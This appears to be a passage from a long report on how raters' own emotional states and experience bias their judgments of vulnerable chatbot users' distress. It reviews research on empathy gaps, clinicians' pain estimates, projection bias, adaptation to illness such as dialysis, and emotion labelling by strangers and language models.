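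Because the lost hikers were fictional, the survey shows that at least one group was wrong, but not which one. An experiment on embarrassment had a correct answer against which predictions could be checked. Researchers offered some students $5 to dance to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Other students in the same room only imagined getting the offer. Both groups also predicted what another student with a real offer would do.

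| | Would dance for $5 | Expected another student to dance | Own lowest price | Expected price of another student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real offer | 8% | 31% | $53 | $19 |
| Imagined offer | 31% | 36% | $21 | $13 |

In a test of the cold-to-hot gap against real decisions, students who imagined the offer were almost four times as likely to say yes as those who faced it. They also expected 36% of others to accept, which was 28 percentage points too high.

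Nearly all the students with a real offer had refused it, yet they still expected 31% of others to accept. Being in the situation helped them judge their own behavior correctly, but they misjudged others because people tend to believe that others are less easily embarrassed than they are. Facing a real offer reduced the error about other people only from 28 percentage points to 23. Putting raters into something like the user's state is therefore unlikely to correct their misjudgments fully, even where it would be ethical.

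Putting people in the same situation as the person they are judging can help somewhat. In a buying game, participants earned money by guessing what mug owners would accept, but they earned less than they could have because they offered too little. Giving buyers their own mugs raised their average offer from $5.36 to $6.24 and increased their profits. In an earlier version of the game, the most profitable offer would have been about $8.

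### Five experiments on being left out

Exclusion and humiliation are closer than thirst and stage fright to the distress that worries people who test chatbots. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes five experiments in which Nordgren, Banas and MacDonald studied both. Most of the experiments used Cyberball, a computer game in which a participant tosses a virtual ball with two other players, whom the computer secretly controls. The participant receives a third of the passes in the fair version and a tenth in the other.

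In the first experiment, some participants were left out of a game, some were included fairly, and some didn't play. They then rated how unpleasant five events would be. Two involved exclusion, such as not being invited to a party, and three involved disappointment, anger or fear. Participants who had been left out rated the two exclusions as worse than the other groups did, but their ratings of the other three events were no different. The second experiment tested whether any bad experience would have this effect. Some participants were included fairly but then told that the game was an intelligence test and that they had scored below average. They did not rate exclusion as more painful, so the effect seems specific to judges who feel excluded themselves.

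The third experiment compared observers' estimates of a player's pain with her own rating. One participant played the unfair game while another watched, and afterwards both rated the player's pain. Observers underestimated it if they believed they were on a different team from the player, but not if they believed they were on hers. The fourth experiment found the same gap in memory. A week after the game, excluded players recalled their mood as significantly better than they had rated it at the time, while the other players remembered theirs accurately.

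The fifth experiment comes closest to harm rating, because the judges were middle-school teachers who deal with bullying at work. They played one version of the ball game for a few minutes, then read an anecdote about a boy, Roger, bullying a girl, Anna. Compared with the other teachers, those excluded in the game thought that Anna suffered more, that Roger deserved harsher punishment and that bullied pupils should get more support from the school. We can't tell from the experiment which teachers were closer to the truth, because nobody could ask Anna.

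In the experiments reported in *What Constitutes Torture?*, people who were mildly cold, tired or excluded were more likely than comfortable people to call an interrogation method torture when it relied on the same discomfort. The fourth experiment found that the comfortable judges were underestimating the discomfort and that the others were not exaggerating it.

*Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy* describes a double-blind trial in which students took either 1,000 mg of acetaminophen (paracetamol) or a placebo and then heard loud blasts of noise. Those on the drug found the noise less unpleasant and also thought it would be less unpleasant for others. This is what one would expect if people use their own sensations to estimate other people's, although the drug could have affected the two ratings separately.

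Exclusion doesn't always make people more sensitive to others. DeWall and Baumeister (2006), in *Alone But Feeling No Pain*, link it to numbness, and Fan, Jie and colleagues (2021), in *Social Exclusion Down-Regulates Pain Empathy at the Late Stage of Empathic Responses*, found that it weakened the later stage of the brain's response to other people's pain. These results needn't conflict with the Cyberball ratings, which rose only for exclusion itself. But they make it risky to assume that a rater who is having a bad time will generally be more sympathetic.

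### When the other person seems different

The Cyberball observers misjudged players on another team. *Polar Opposites* (O'Brien and Ellsworth, The Jury Expert, 2012) reports a sharper version of this effect. In a Michigan January, with an average temperature of 6°F (−14°C), 120 students at an outdoor bus stop or inside the library read about a hiker lost in winter. The hiker was either a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights or a right-wing Republican who opposed them. In a second study, 141 students ate salty snacks with or without water and read the same story. The table shows the share of students who thought the hiker would suffer most from cold (first study) or thirst (second study).

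| Judge's own state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposed politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors in the cold | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Thirsty | 71% | 37% |
| Not thirsty | 20% | 26% |

The judge's own discomfort had a large effect on judgments of a like-minded hiker and no reliable effect on judgments of an opponent. The first study is weaker because students waiting for a bus may differ from students in a library, but in the second, researchers assigned snacks and water at random. A small follow-up suggests the same limit applies to spending. Hungry students wanted their own university to spend about 19% of its budget on food, while students who had eaten wanted 11%. Both groups wanted a rival university to spend about 11%.

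It is less clear what judges rely on when they set their own state aside. O'Brien and Ellsworth doubt that it is a stereotype, because there is no obvious stereotype about how thirsty Republicans get. The severity ratings suggest that judges of an opponent fell back on the moderate, general-purpose estimate that a comfortable person would have given. On a scale from 0 to 10, comfortable students rated the hiker's cold or thirst between 5.4 and 5.7, whatever his politics. Cold or thirsty students gave an opponent a similar rating, 5.7 or 5.8, but rated a like-minded hiker at 7.5 or 7.8.

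Judges may use a stereotype instead when one is available. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which participants who had thought about how they differed from a group of teenagers relied more on gender stereotypes to predict which films the teenagers would like. Other judges may go further and assume the reverse of their own view, a habit called counter-projection. *Counter-Projection in a Polarized Political Climate* (Denning, 2022) examines this habit. For vulnerable users, the most worrying belief is that hardship toughens people. In one series of experiments, participants expected Black people to feel less social pain than white people, and assumptions about who had lived through more hardship helped to explain the difference. A rater with that belief could read about a persona with debts and evictions and conclude that another setback would hardly hurt them.

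Not every study finds that social distance matters. *Does social distance modulate adults' egocentric biases when reasoning about false beliefs?* reports three experiments in which people were about as egocentric towards out-group members, and even other species, as towards their own group. But those experiments concerned knowledge, and people may project what they know onto a stranger more easily than what they feel.

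A calm rater has no cold or thirst to project, so political distance can't stop her from projecting it, and the finding affects her less than it first seems. It matters more for attempts to improve her judgment by having her briefly feel something like the user's state, which may help least with the users who seem most alien to her. O'Brien and Ellsworth make this point about homeless people, whose hunger a well-fed person may not appreciate any better after skipping a meal.

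### Clinicians' estimates of pain

Doctors and nurses judge other people's pain every day, with training and with the patient in front of them. If the empathy gap were limited to students in experiments, these clinicians should not show it.

A 2018 review of 80 studies (20,496 patients) compared patients' ratings of their pain with professionals' ratings made within 24 hours. It counted only differences of at least 10% of the maximum score. Professionals underestimated pain in 62 studies (78%) and overestimated it in one, and the other 17 found no difference. Ten of the 11 highest-quality studies found underestimation. Professionals tended to underestimate pain more when it was more severe. A 2015 review of 60 studies seems much more favourable, concluding that healthcare providers' accuracy was moderate to good.

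Both can be true if clinicians rank patients by pain accurately but misjudge how much pain they are in. In this invented example, a clinician estimates five patients' pain on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Patient | Own rating | Clinician's estimate | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Mean | 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |

The clinician's estimates are 1.6 points too low on average, and the error is largest for the patient in most pain. But the clinician ranks every patient correctly, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings is 0.99, so a reviewer who looked only at the correlation would call the clinician excellent.

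Judges can be right in most cases and still be biased in one direction. *Individual Differences and Similarities in the Judgement of Facial Pain* describes a study of nurses and patients with coronary artery disease. The nurses were accurate 60% of the time, underestimated pain in 27.6% of cases and overestimated it in 12.4%, so their average estimate was too low.

*Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians* (Alotaibi, Aljahany et al., 2022) compared physicians' and patients' ratings of pain for 77 emergency patients in Saudi Arabia. The physicians made their estimates without asking for the patient's score. Their estimates averaged 6.3 out of 10, against 7.0 for the patients' own ratings, and were too low in 70% of cases. The physicians' scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.0 against 3.1. They rated 26% of patients as being in severe pain, while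 48% of patients rated themselves that way. The small difference in averages understates the disagreement because large overestimates for some patients offset the many underestimates.

Alotaibi and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have been more objective than the patients, since every patient whose pain they underestimated improved with treatment. This is weak evidence, because patients who start with a pain score of 8 have more room to improve than those who start at 4, and relief after a painkiller doesn't show that the pain was mild beforehand.

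A better reason to be careful with the finding about severe pain is that the scale stops at 10. A judge can only match or underestimate a patient's report of 10, so any imprecise judge will seem to underestimate the worst pain. But the same imprecision should produce overestimates of mild pain, and it doesn't easily explain why underestimation is so much more common overall.

It is also uncertain whether an empathy gap causes clinicians to underestimate pain. *Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* calls the causes unclear and describes a popular rival theory, that daily contact with extreme suffering shifts clinicians' idea of what counts as a 10 on a pain scale. If so, a doctor might sense a patient's pain quite accurately and still write down a lower number. The theory fits reports that underestimation grows with long experience, but it fits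 less well with signs that underestimation begins at university, before students have seen much suffering.

The distinction matters because the tester can address differences in how judges use the scale by describing what each score means, but a clearer scale won't help judges who fail to grasp how bad the state is.

### Attempts to replicate

Many well-known findings in social psychology have failed to replicate in other laboratories, as *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) acknowledges. The experiments on hikers, dancing and exclusion date from the same period and used much the same methods, and several come from the researchers who proposed the dual judgment model. The differences they found are also very large for groups of about 30 people, which is often a sign that a repeat would find a smaller difference.

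There seem to be no failed replications of these experiments on record, but no large replications either. The closest is *Projection of visceral needs* (Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer, 2017), which set out to replicate and extend the work on thirst. In its two studies, people projected thirst onto others more when they were thirsty themselves, and more onto someone they felt similar to. The effect disappeared once they had drunk. These results support both O'Brien and Ellsworth and the original hiker study, and suggest that any benefit from putting raters in the user's state would be brief.

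Other groups have found related effects with different methods. In *Affective states influence emotion perception*, people were more likely to classify ambiguous faces as happy when they felt happy than when they felt sad. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* extends the comparison of hypothetical and real choices to choices about eating unpleasant food.

Some related claims have failed when tested. Three laboratories with 861 participants in total found no sign that handling a hot pack makes people more generous (*Replication of “Experiencing Physical Warmth Promotes Interpersonal Warmth”*). Neal, Pepper and colleagues (2023) twice failed to find that hungry people's attention jumps to food (*No effect of hunger on attentional capture by food cues*). The hot-pack result concerns a different idea, but the hunger result is more relevant because Van Boven and colleagues explain the gap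 partly by shifts of attention. The gap could be real even if that part of their explanation is wrong.

The direction of the cold-to-hot error seems fairly reliable. The error appears in real decisions about dancing, and dozens of hospital studies found a very similar one, whatever its cause. The sizes of the laboratory effects are much less reliable.

### The rater at a desk

A paid rater reading a crisis conversation is in the same position as the comfortable judges in these studies, so she will probably score the user's distress too low. She may still put the conversations in roughly the right order. Clinicians underestimate pain most when it is most severe, so the biggest concern for a tester is the top of the scale, where a threshold for withdrawing a response is likely to be.

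We don't know how large a calm rater's error will be. For ethical reasons, the experiments induced only mild, brief states, and none involved suicidal people or conversations with a chatbot. Stronger feelings seem to widen the gap. Buyers underestimated owners' prices by $1.41 for a chocolate bar and by $0.56 for a highlighter pen, which arouses less emotion. These figures are not a sound basis for estimating the error in a suicidal crisis.

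Unlike the readers of the hiker story, the rater also has the user's own words. A user who writes that she can't stop shaking has told the rater part of how she feels, which should narrow the gap. This helps less when a language model wrote the user's messages, because the words aren't evidence of what a real person in that state would feel or say.

Being calm may distort a rater's predictions of what the user will do next more than predictions of how she feels. The dancing students overestimated their courage, and Van Boven and colleagues report that people also underestimate how hard it is to ask for help, so they assume that anyone who stays silent doesn't need it. A calm rater may therefore expect the borrower to ring the debt-advice service because that is the sensible thing to do. Calm judges are also quicker to blame. People who were not hungry judged impulsive eating more harshly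 than hungry people did, and a rater who thinks the user should have known better may score the chatbot's encouragement as less harmful than it was.

Practice could make a rater worse at predicting first reactions. In one experiment, participants who copied out a joke five times found it less funny than those who copied it once, and they also expected it to amuse first-time readers less. A rater on her two-hundredth crisis transcript may similarly misjudge how a cruel reply affects someone reading it for the first time. This extrapolates from jokes, but testers could easily check for it by inserting the same response early and late in a rater's workload.

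What raters learn from feedback on one topic may not carry over to another. In the buying game, participants learned over four rounds to make higher offers for one object. When the object changed, their offers fell back to where they had started. A rater who learns to score replies about debt more severely might have to relearn this for replies about eating disorders.

Raters should not see one another's scores. In *Social Influences on Pain Observation*, Zhang, Wager and Koban (2023) found that even arbitrary opinions from other raters shifted people's judgments of pain in pictures of injuries. Sharing scores would make a panel of calm raters agree more closely without helping any of them better understand the user's distress.

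Imagining the state in detail might help a little. In *Mental Simulation of Visceral States Affects Preferences and Behavior* (2018), people who imagined being cold or hungry changed their preferences as if they really were, and they attributed the imagined state to people similar to themselves. Imagining a state generally has weaker effects than experiencing it, though. The exercise focuses on a particular bodily state, unlike the general instruction to take someone's perspective. No one has tested whether it makes judgments more accurate or only higher. Nordgren suggests telling people that others' pain is worse than it looks, but this would also raise scores for users who are not in distress.

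A model judge doesn't get hungry or tired, so the experiments that changed human judges' states have no direct counterpart for models. A model could still score distress as low as human raters do if it learned from their ratings.

How far ahead a rater has to look also affects whether she overestimates or underestimates distress. People often overestimate how strongly events will affect their feelings, an error psychologists call the *impact bias*. Van Boven and colleagues attribute it to people failing to foresee how they will cope, for instance by coming to see a bad event as normal. They think people are more likely to underestimate their feelings at times when something keeps their attention on the distressing part of a situation. For example, people who had recently been through a break-up felt worse on Valentine's Day than they had expected. A rater could therefore underestimate how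 much the refusal upsets the borrower tonight, with the bill in front of her, and overestimate how much it will still upset her in six months. A single distress score would mix the two errors, so testers should ask about each time separately.

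## Projection bias and the misjudging of lasting hardship

*Projection bias* could explain why a rater would underestimate the borrower's distress tonight but overestimate what it will be in six months. It is the tendency to predict that feelings or preferences in another state will be closer to one's present ones than they are. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) review the evidence in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* and conclude that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how much.

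One of their examples is a study of office workers who chose a snack to receive a week later. Some would receive it late in the afternoon, when they could expect to be hungry, and others just after lunch. The researchers also varied whether the workers were hungry when they chose. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar.

| | Will be hungry | Will be full |
|---|---|---|
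| Hungry now | 78% | 42% |
| Full now | 56% | 26% |

Workers who had just eaten knew they would want something different when hungry, since 56% chose an unhealthy snack for the afternoon and only 26% chose one for after lunch. But among workers who were already hungry, 78% chose an unhealthy snack for the afternoon.

### The formula

Loewenstein and colleagues express the bias as a weighted average:

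ũ(c, s | s′) = (1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′)

Here c is whatever the person experiences, such as a snack, an illness or a message from a chatbot. She is now in state s′ and will be in state s. Her true *utility*, u, is how good or bad c is for her in a given state, and ũ is the utility she predicts. The strength of the bias, α, ranges from 0, where she predicts correctly, to 1, where she expects to feel in the other state exactly as she would feel now.

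The snack study gives a rough estimate of α if we treat the choices of workers whose present and future hunger matched as their true preferences. The true difference between being hungry and being full is then 78 − 26 = 52 percentage points. Full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry fell 22 points short of 78%, so their α is 22/52, or about 0.42. For hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full, α is 16/52, or about 0.31. These figures are only illustrations, because the share of people who choose a Mars bar isn't a measure of utility.

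The formula works equally well with distress in place of utility. Suppose a message causes distress of 9 out of 10 in a crisis and 3 when calm. With α = 0.4, a calm judge predicts

0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6

which is 2.4 points too low. She knows that the message would hurt more in a crisis, but not how much more.

Using one α for everything is a simplification. Loewenstein and colleagues acknowledge that it implies someone who is neither thirsty nor addicted to cocaine would be equally bad at predicting both states, though almost everyone has been thirsty and few people have been addicted.

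### From one's own future to other people

The formula describes predictions about one's own future, but a rater is judging somebody else. In *Failures in Forecasting*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) tested whether the bias also affects predictions about other people. They had workers complete either 5 or 20 rounds of a tedious task and then state how much more they would do for extra pay. A second group did the same task and guessed the workers' answers, with a reward for accuracy.

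On average, people accurately guessed how much work others would do when both groups were tired or both were fresh. Fresh people overestimated how much tired workers would do by about 50%, and tired people underestimated how much fresh workers would do by about 21%. When fresh workers predicted how much they would do once tired, they overestimated by about 30%. People may therefore misjudge others more than they misjudge themselves, although Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch call this evidence only suggestive.

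Roughly half of the 50% arose because fresh people didn't yet know how tiring the task would become, rather than from projection. Inexperience can't explain the tired people's errors, since they had recently been fresh themselves. Some of them had guessed correctly about fresh workers at the start, then lowered their guesses by about 19% once they were tired, so they became less accurate as they gained experience of the task.

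### Getting used to an illness

The same bias can make a judge overestimate suffering when the other person has had time to get used to her situation. *Adaptation* is the change in a person's feelings and preferences as she gets used to her circumstances. *Adaptation and illness severity* (2023) stresses that the circumstances stay the same, while the person's attitude to them, experience of them or way of handling them changes. Part of the change is practical, such as learning to use a walking stick or swapping football for a sport that is easier on the knees (Brazier, Rowen and colleagues, 2017, *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation*). People may also lower their expectations or change their minds about what matters in life.

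In the formula, the illness is c and the state is how accustomed the person is to it. Suppose kidney failure causes distress of 7 in someone who isn't used to it and 3 in someone who is. A healthy judge is not used to it, so with the same α of 0.4 he predicts

0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 4.6

for a long-standing patient, which is 1.6 points too high. He expects some adaptation but too little.

This fits a pattern called the *disability paradox*. People with disabilities report being about as happy as non-disabled people, who tend to imagine that life with a disability would be miserable. The best-known figures come from a 1978 survey about dialysis, which uses a machine to do the work of failed kidneys. On a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people guessed 0.39. For colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to a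 bag outside the body, *Decision-making strategies* reports a smaller gap, with ratings of 0.92 from patients and 0.80 from people without a colostomy.

Patients and healthy people might use such scales differently. One study avoids much of this problem by following the same people over time. Patients waiting for a kidney transplant predicted what their quality of life would be in a year, with and without a transplant. Those who got one had a lower quality of life than they had predicted, and those who didn't had a higher one. Both groups had overestimated how much difference the operation would make.

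Researchers still disagree about how general the gap is. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* describes two meta-analyses. The earlier one found no significant difference between patients and the public, but the later, more extensive one did.

### A week of moods on dialysis

Patients might also exaggerate their well-being, for instance to avoid seeming like complainers to their caregivers. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to get around this by measuring mood as it happened. They gave handheld computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, education, race and sex. For a week the device beeped at random moments, usually once in every 90 minutes of the day, and participants rated the mood they had been in just before the beep on a scale from −2 (very unpleasant) to +2 (very pleasant).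 Each person answered about 40 times.

Participants also estimated their mood in a typical week. At the end, they read a description of a dialysis patient and estimated how they would feel as that person. Most of the healthy participants had to imagine having been on dialysis for at least a year.

| Average mood, −2 to +2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
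| Own estimate beforehand for a typical week | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Imagining life as the patient described | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | – |

The recorded difference between the groups was 0.13 points, which could be due to chance. The study would probably have detected a difference of 0.23 or more. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by about a point and make it unpleasant on balance, but the patients' mood was clearly pleasant.

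Their task was almost the same as a persona-based rater's. They had a written description and a clear instruction to imagine being the person in it, but their estimates still had the wrong sign. The description doesn't seem to have misled them, because patients who read it gave an estimate very close to their own typical week.

Only 35% of the eligible patients agreed to take part, and these may have been the happier ones, but those who declined reported a similar average mood, 0.74, on a short questionnaire. Patients may also have lowered their idea of what counts as "very pleasant". Riis and colleagues doubt this, partly because in other research the gap between patients and healthy people grew when the scales were defined more precisely.

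Living with an illness doesn't give people full insight into adaptation. The patients thought their mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people recorded. In two studies by Peeters, Smith and colleagues, people with recent disabilities made the opposite mistake, expecting their well-being to improve significantly when it hardly did. A rater would therefore be unwise to approve a chatbot's reply that assures a newly disabled user she will soon feel better.

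A patient can also be in a normal mood and still be worse off because of the illness. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, asked colostomy patients to imagine having 120 months to live and to say how many they would give up to have normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, even though the patients' moods were much like those of healthy people. If a chatbot's bad advice leads to a user having a colostomy, judging the harm by her mood a few years later will understate it.

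### What healthy people leave out

Another explanation for these errors, besides projection, is the *focusing illusion*, in which people asked about a change attend only to what would change. Someone imagining dialysis thinks of the machine and the strict diet but forgets lunch with friends, television and the other things that would fill most of the week. Treatment takes about nine hours a week, or 5% of the time, and patients can read or talk during it.

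The focusing illusion is a plausible explanation, but direct tests have not supported it. Loewenstein and colleagues cite experiments that tried various ways of getting healthy people to think about more than the illness. If the focusing illusion were the main cause, their estimates of patients' quality of life should have risen, but they fell. Getting people to think carefully about adaptation sometimes brought their estimates closer to what patients reported, which suggests that overlooking adaptation is the larger problem.

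Brazier and colleagues add that people who read about blindness may be judging what it is like to go blind, rather than what it is like to have been blind for years, as intended. Descriptions can also mean different things to people who have a condition and people who only read about it. Brazier and colleagues quote a patient with a spinal cord injury who, when answering a questionnaire item about walking, "just kind of took it as wheeling".

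A persona for a vulnerable user is usually a list of her problems, which gives a rater little reason to think of anything else. These findings suggest adding how long she has lived with each problem and how she now manages it, which healthy people tend to overlook. Adding cheerful details about her hobbies might help less, judging by the failed attempts to widen people's attention.

Healthy people also overlook how much patients with the same illness differ. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues (2006), in *It must be awful for them*, asked 159 patients with lung disease and 196 healthy people to rate the quality of life of people with the disease from 0 to 100. The cases ranged from a mild one, in which the person got out of breath only after something like jogging three blocks, to a severe one, in which the person was breathless while sitting in a chair.

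| Rated with no other case for comparison | Mild case | Severe case | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 55 | 39 | 16 |
| Patients | 70 | 42 | 29 |

Healthy people seem to have reacted mainly to the words "lung condition". They rated the severe case only about 3 points lower than patients did, but the mild case 15 points lower, even though many healthy people couldn't jog three blocks comfortably either. Lacey and colleagues suggest that someone in full health sees both cases as losses and is less sensitive to the further loss from mild to severe. Most patients are somewhere between the two, so the mild case looks like a clear improvement to them and the severe case like a clear decline.

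Seeing the whole range of severity helped raters tell the cases apart. When participants read and rated five cases together, the difference between mild and severe grew to 45 points for healthy people and 67 for patients. The result was much the same for some additional healthy participants who read all five but rated only one. A tester could therefore, with little extra work, show raters a few examples from mild to severe before they score anything. This would help raters separate mild cases from severe ones, but it wouldn't tell them where on the scale each case belongs, since patients' own ratings moved just as much.

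### Pain, depression and hardship that may end

For chronic pain, healthy people may make the opposite error. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) expected people to underestimate conditions that are subjective and have no clear outward signs. They described life with either mild or severe chronic pain to 2,656 American internet users, some of whom had chronic head or back pain, and asked how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid it. People in severe pain rated life with mild pain lower than people with little or no pain did. People in moderate or severe pain also rated life with severe pain lower than pain-free people did.

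People in severe pain took a mild case seriously, though they might have been expected to dismiss it by comparison with their own, and this makes the result more convincing. But people in constant pain may also have other troubles that make them more willing to give up years of life.

Other surveys suggest the opposite. Brazier and colleagues describe a comparison of 3,376 patients with eight conditions, who rated their own health, and 2,997 members of the public, who rated imagined states. Pain lowered the patients' ratings less than it lowered the public's. The surveys asked different questions, since one had everybody value the same description of chronic pain and the other had patients value their own health as a whole. People with the worst pain may also be the least likely to fill in a questionnaire, which would make living with pain look better than it is. It is still unsettled whether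 people who imagine chronic pain overestimate or underestimate how bad it is to live with.

The evidence on anxiety and depression is more consistent. In the same comparison, these conditions lowered patients' ratings by more than the public's ratings implied. Brazier and colleagues also cite research in which people with experience of mental health problems valued such states lower than the general population did, although the states were hypothetical. In very large Swedish and Chinese surveys, anxiety and depression affected people's ratings of their own health more than any other problem measured, including pain and poor mobility. These surveys show how much the conditions matter to the people who have them, but don't by themselves show that others underestimate the effect.

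Depression might differ from kidney failure because low mood is a large part of the illness itself. A dialysis patient can regain her good mood while her kidneys stay as bad as before, but someone with depression has much less room to adapt without recovering.

Adaptation can also stall if people expect their situation to improve. For *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) surveyed 71 patients over six months, starting soon after a colostomy or a similar operation. Surgeons might later reverse the operation for 41 of them, while the other 30 knew that theirs was permanent. On a ladder from 0 (worst possible life) to 10 (best possible life), the permanent group rose from 5.6 to 6.9, and the group with a chance of reversal slipped from 5.8 to 5.3. The two groups reported similar trouble with symptoms.

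The study was small, with only 33 patients giving usable answers at both the start and the end. The researchers could not assign the operations at random, though anatomy largely determines which kind a patient gets. If the finding holds, a rater who assumes a temporary problem is easier to live with than a lasting one could misjudge how the user feels.

The borrower's debts resemble the reversible operation more than the permanent one. She hopes to pay them off but doesn't know when, and each letter from a lender reminds her of them. Loewenstein and colleagues list obstacles to adaptation that include uncertainty about whether a situation is permanent and repeated reminders of how things used to be. This suggests people adapt less to debt than to dialysis, but the illness studies can't confirm it.

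### The direction of error for different users

| User's condition | Likely error of a judge who isn't in it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acute state, such as panic, craving or sudden pain | Underestimates its strength | Fairly consistent across experiments and hospital studies |
| Lasting condition that outsiders can easily picture, such as kidney failure or a colostomy | Overestimates the misery | Good for dialysis; the gap varies with the condition and its severity |
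| Lasting chronic pain, with little to see | Uncertain | Surveys conflict |
| Lasting anxiety or depression | Underestimates the misery | Moderate, and mostly from health surveys |
| Long hardship that may end | Overestimates less, and may underestimate | One small study of surgery patients |

There is more evidence that misjudgment depends on whether a condition is acute or lasting than on whether it is visible. Clinicians underestimated acute pain even with the patient in front of them, so seeing the patient doesn't prevent the error. The visible and invisible lasting conditions that researchers have studied also differ in how far people adapt to them, and none of these studies separated the effect of visibility from that of adaptation. In a chat transcript, every condition is invisible unless the user or the persona mentions it.

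A user can belong in more than one row. A man who has lived contentedly on dialysis for years may still panic when a chatbot misreads his blood test. A rater could overestimate how unhappy he is in general and underestimate how frightened he is at that moment.

### Why adding points to every score fails

Calm raters underestimate crises, but raising all harm scores by the same amount to compensate can make predictions about lasting hardship worse. In the invented examples, adding 2.4 points corrects the prediction for the user in crisis from 6.6 to 9. It also raises the prediction for the long-standing kidney patient from 4.6 to 7, when the right answer is 3, so the error grows from 1.6 points to 4. Lowering every score would instead make the prediction for the user in crisis less accurate.

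Separate corrections for acute and lasting conditions would be better but still not enough, because misjudging how bad a life is can raise or lower a harm score, depending on what the chatbot advises. The dialysis ratings of 0.56 and 0.39 illustrate this if they are treated as the value of a year of life.

Suppose a chatbot persuades a patient to stop dialysis, and she dies. Patients rate a year on dialysis at 0.56, where 1 is perfect health, so a healthy judge who rates it at 0.39 understates the loss by 30%. Now suppose the chatbot tells a healthy user to ignore early symptoms, and he ends up on dialysis. Based on the patients' ratings, he loses 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 for each year on dialysis. The judge puts the loss at 1 − 0.39 = 0.61, which overstates it by 39%. The same mistaken belief about dialysis causes both errors, so raising the judge's harm scores for kidney patients would reduce the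 first error but increase the second.

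## Do raters who share the user's identity or experience judge better?

Healthy people who imagined life on dialysis misjudged it badly. Hiring raters who resemble the user is an obvious remedy for such errors, but people can be close to the borrower with the high-interest loan in very different ways. Another woman of her age and race may never have owed anything. A man who paid off his debts five years ago has been through something similar. A debt adviser works with people like her every day. Only the borrower herself has received this answer about this loan. Each of them knows something the others don't and is likely to make different mistakes.

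### Strangers and the author of a post

*Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how well strangers can tell which emotions someone meant to express. In the study, 123 Americans uploaded screenshots of 729 of their own social media posts and ticked every emotion each post expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". For each post, six other people and five language models then tried to identify the author's emotions from the same list. Three of the people were *in-group raters*, who matched the author's age group, gender and race, and three were *out-group raters*, who differed on at least two of these traits.

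The researchers compared each panel's majority verdict with the author's own choices. Agreement was low for both people and models, with kappa ranging from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion.

Li and colleagues also report *F1*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines two rates. Suppose authors tick sadness for 40 posts and raters tick it for 20, with 10 posts in common. *Precision* is the share of the raters' choices that are correct, here 10 of 20, or 50%. *Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is 10 of 40, or 25%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

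F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75 ≈ 0.33

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two rates, so a rater can't get a good score just by ticking everything. The figures below are *macro* averages, which give every emotion equal weight, however rare it is.

| Panel | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-group raters | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
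| Out-group raters | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

When the models named an emotion, they were right about as often as the people, but they found far more of the emotions that authors had ticked. In-group raters still matched or beat the models on grief and sadness, which matter more for harm testing than joy does. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, two versions of Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Much newer models have replaced all of them, so their scores are a poor guide to what a model judge can do now.

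The scores probably make strangers look worse than they are. With 28 options, a rater who ticks joy when the author ticked excitement gets no credit, even though she understood the post quite well. Some authors also ticked "neutral" for obviously emotional posts, and Li and colleagues suspect that some of these labels were careless. But many mismatches occurred because strangers lacked information. For example, one author introduced a pet dove called Toki in a few words and a smiley, and meant to express love, excitement and optimism. Strangers did best when the post contained a phrase such as "thank you" or a word such as "happy". So a rater will find it easier to judge a user who states her feelings than one who only asks about interest rates.

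Kim, Razi and colleagues (2021), in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, studied posts on TalkLife, a peer-support app whose users are mostly between 15 and 24. Users file each of their posts under a topic, such as bullying or family. The researchers took 1,200 posts that users had filed under bullying and 800 from four related topics, leaving out posts that used the word "bully" or a variant. Five students then sorted all 2,000 posts into the same five topics.

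The students labelled only 535 posts as bullying. Even if all of these were among the authors' 1,200, the students missed 665, or 55%, although all of them had experienced bullying or seen people describe it online. After they discussed 352 disputed posts for two hours, their agreement rose from a kappa of 0.47 to 0.79.

The 55% can't be read simply as an error rate, because the students and the posts' authors may have been answering different questions. The students agreed in their discussion to count a post only if it was clearly about bullying, whereas an author might choose the topic because of who would read the post there. One post under bullying, for instance, is a general protest at men who treat a short skirt as an invitation. But the students' labels also led a classifier to miss much less ambiguous posts, including one by somebody who was tired of being "picked on by others" and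 wanted to die.

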